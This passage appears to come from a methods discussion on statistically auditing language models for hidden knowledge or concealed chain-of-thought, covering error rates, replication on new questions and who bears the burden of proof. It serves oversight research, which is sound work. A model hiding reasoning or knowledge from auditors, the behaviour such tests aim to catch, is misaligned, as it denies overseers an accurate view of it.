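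The auditor can also accept a higher family-wise error rate, such as 20%, and treat any finding as a reason for a second test on new questions. A real recovery should appear again in that test, but a chance result probably won't. Publishing the uncorrected p-values alongside the corrected ones, as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* does, lets readers who weigh false positives and false negatives differently apply their own rule.

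The objection is much weaker if the auditor presumes that the knowledge is present. The developer must then show that the model stays within the margin after every attempt, so adding attempts no longer helps.
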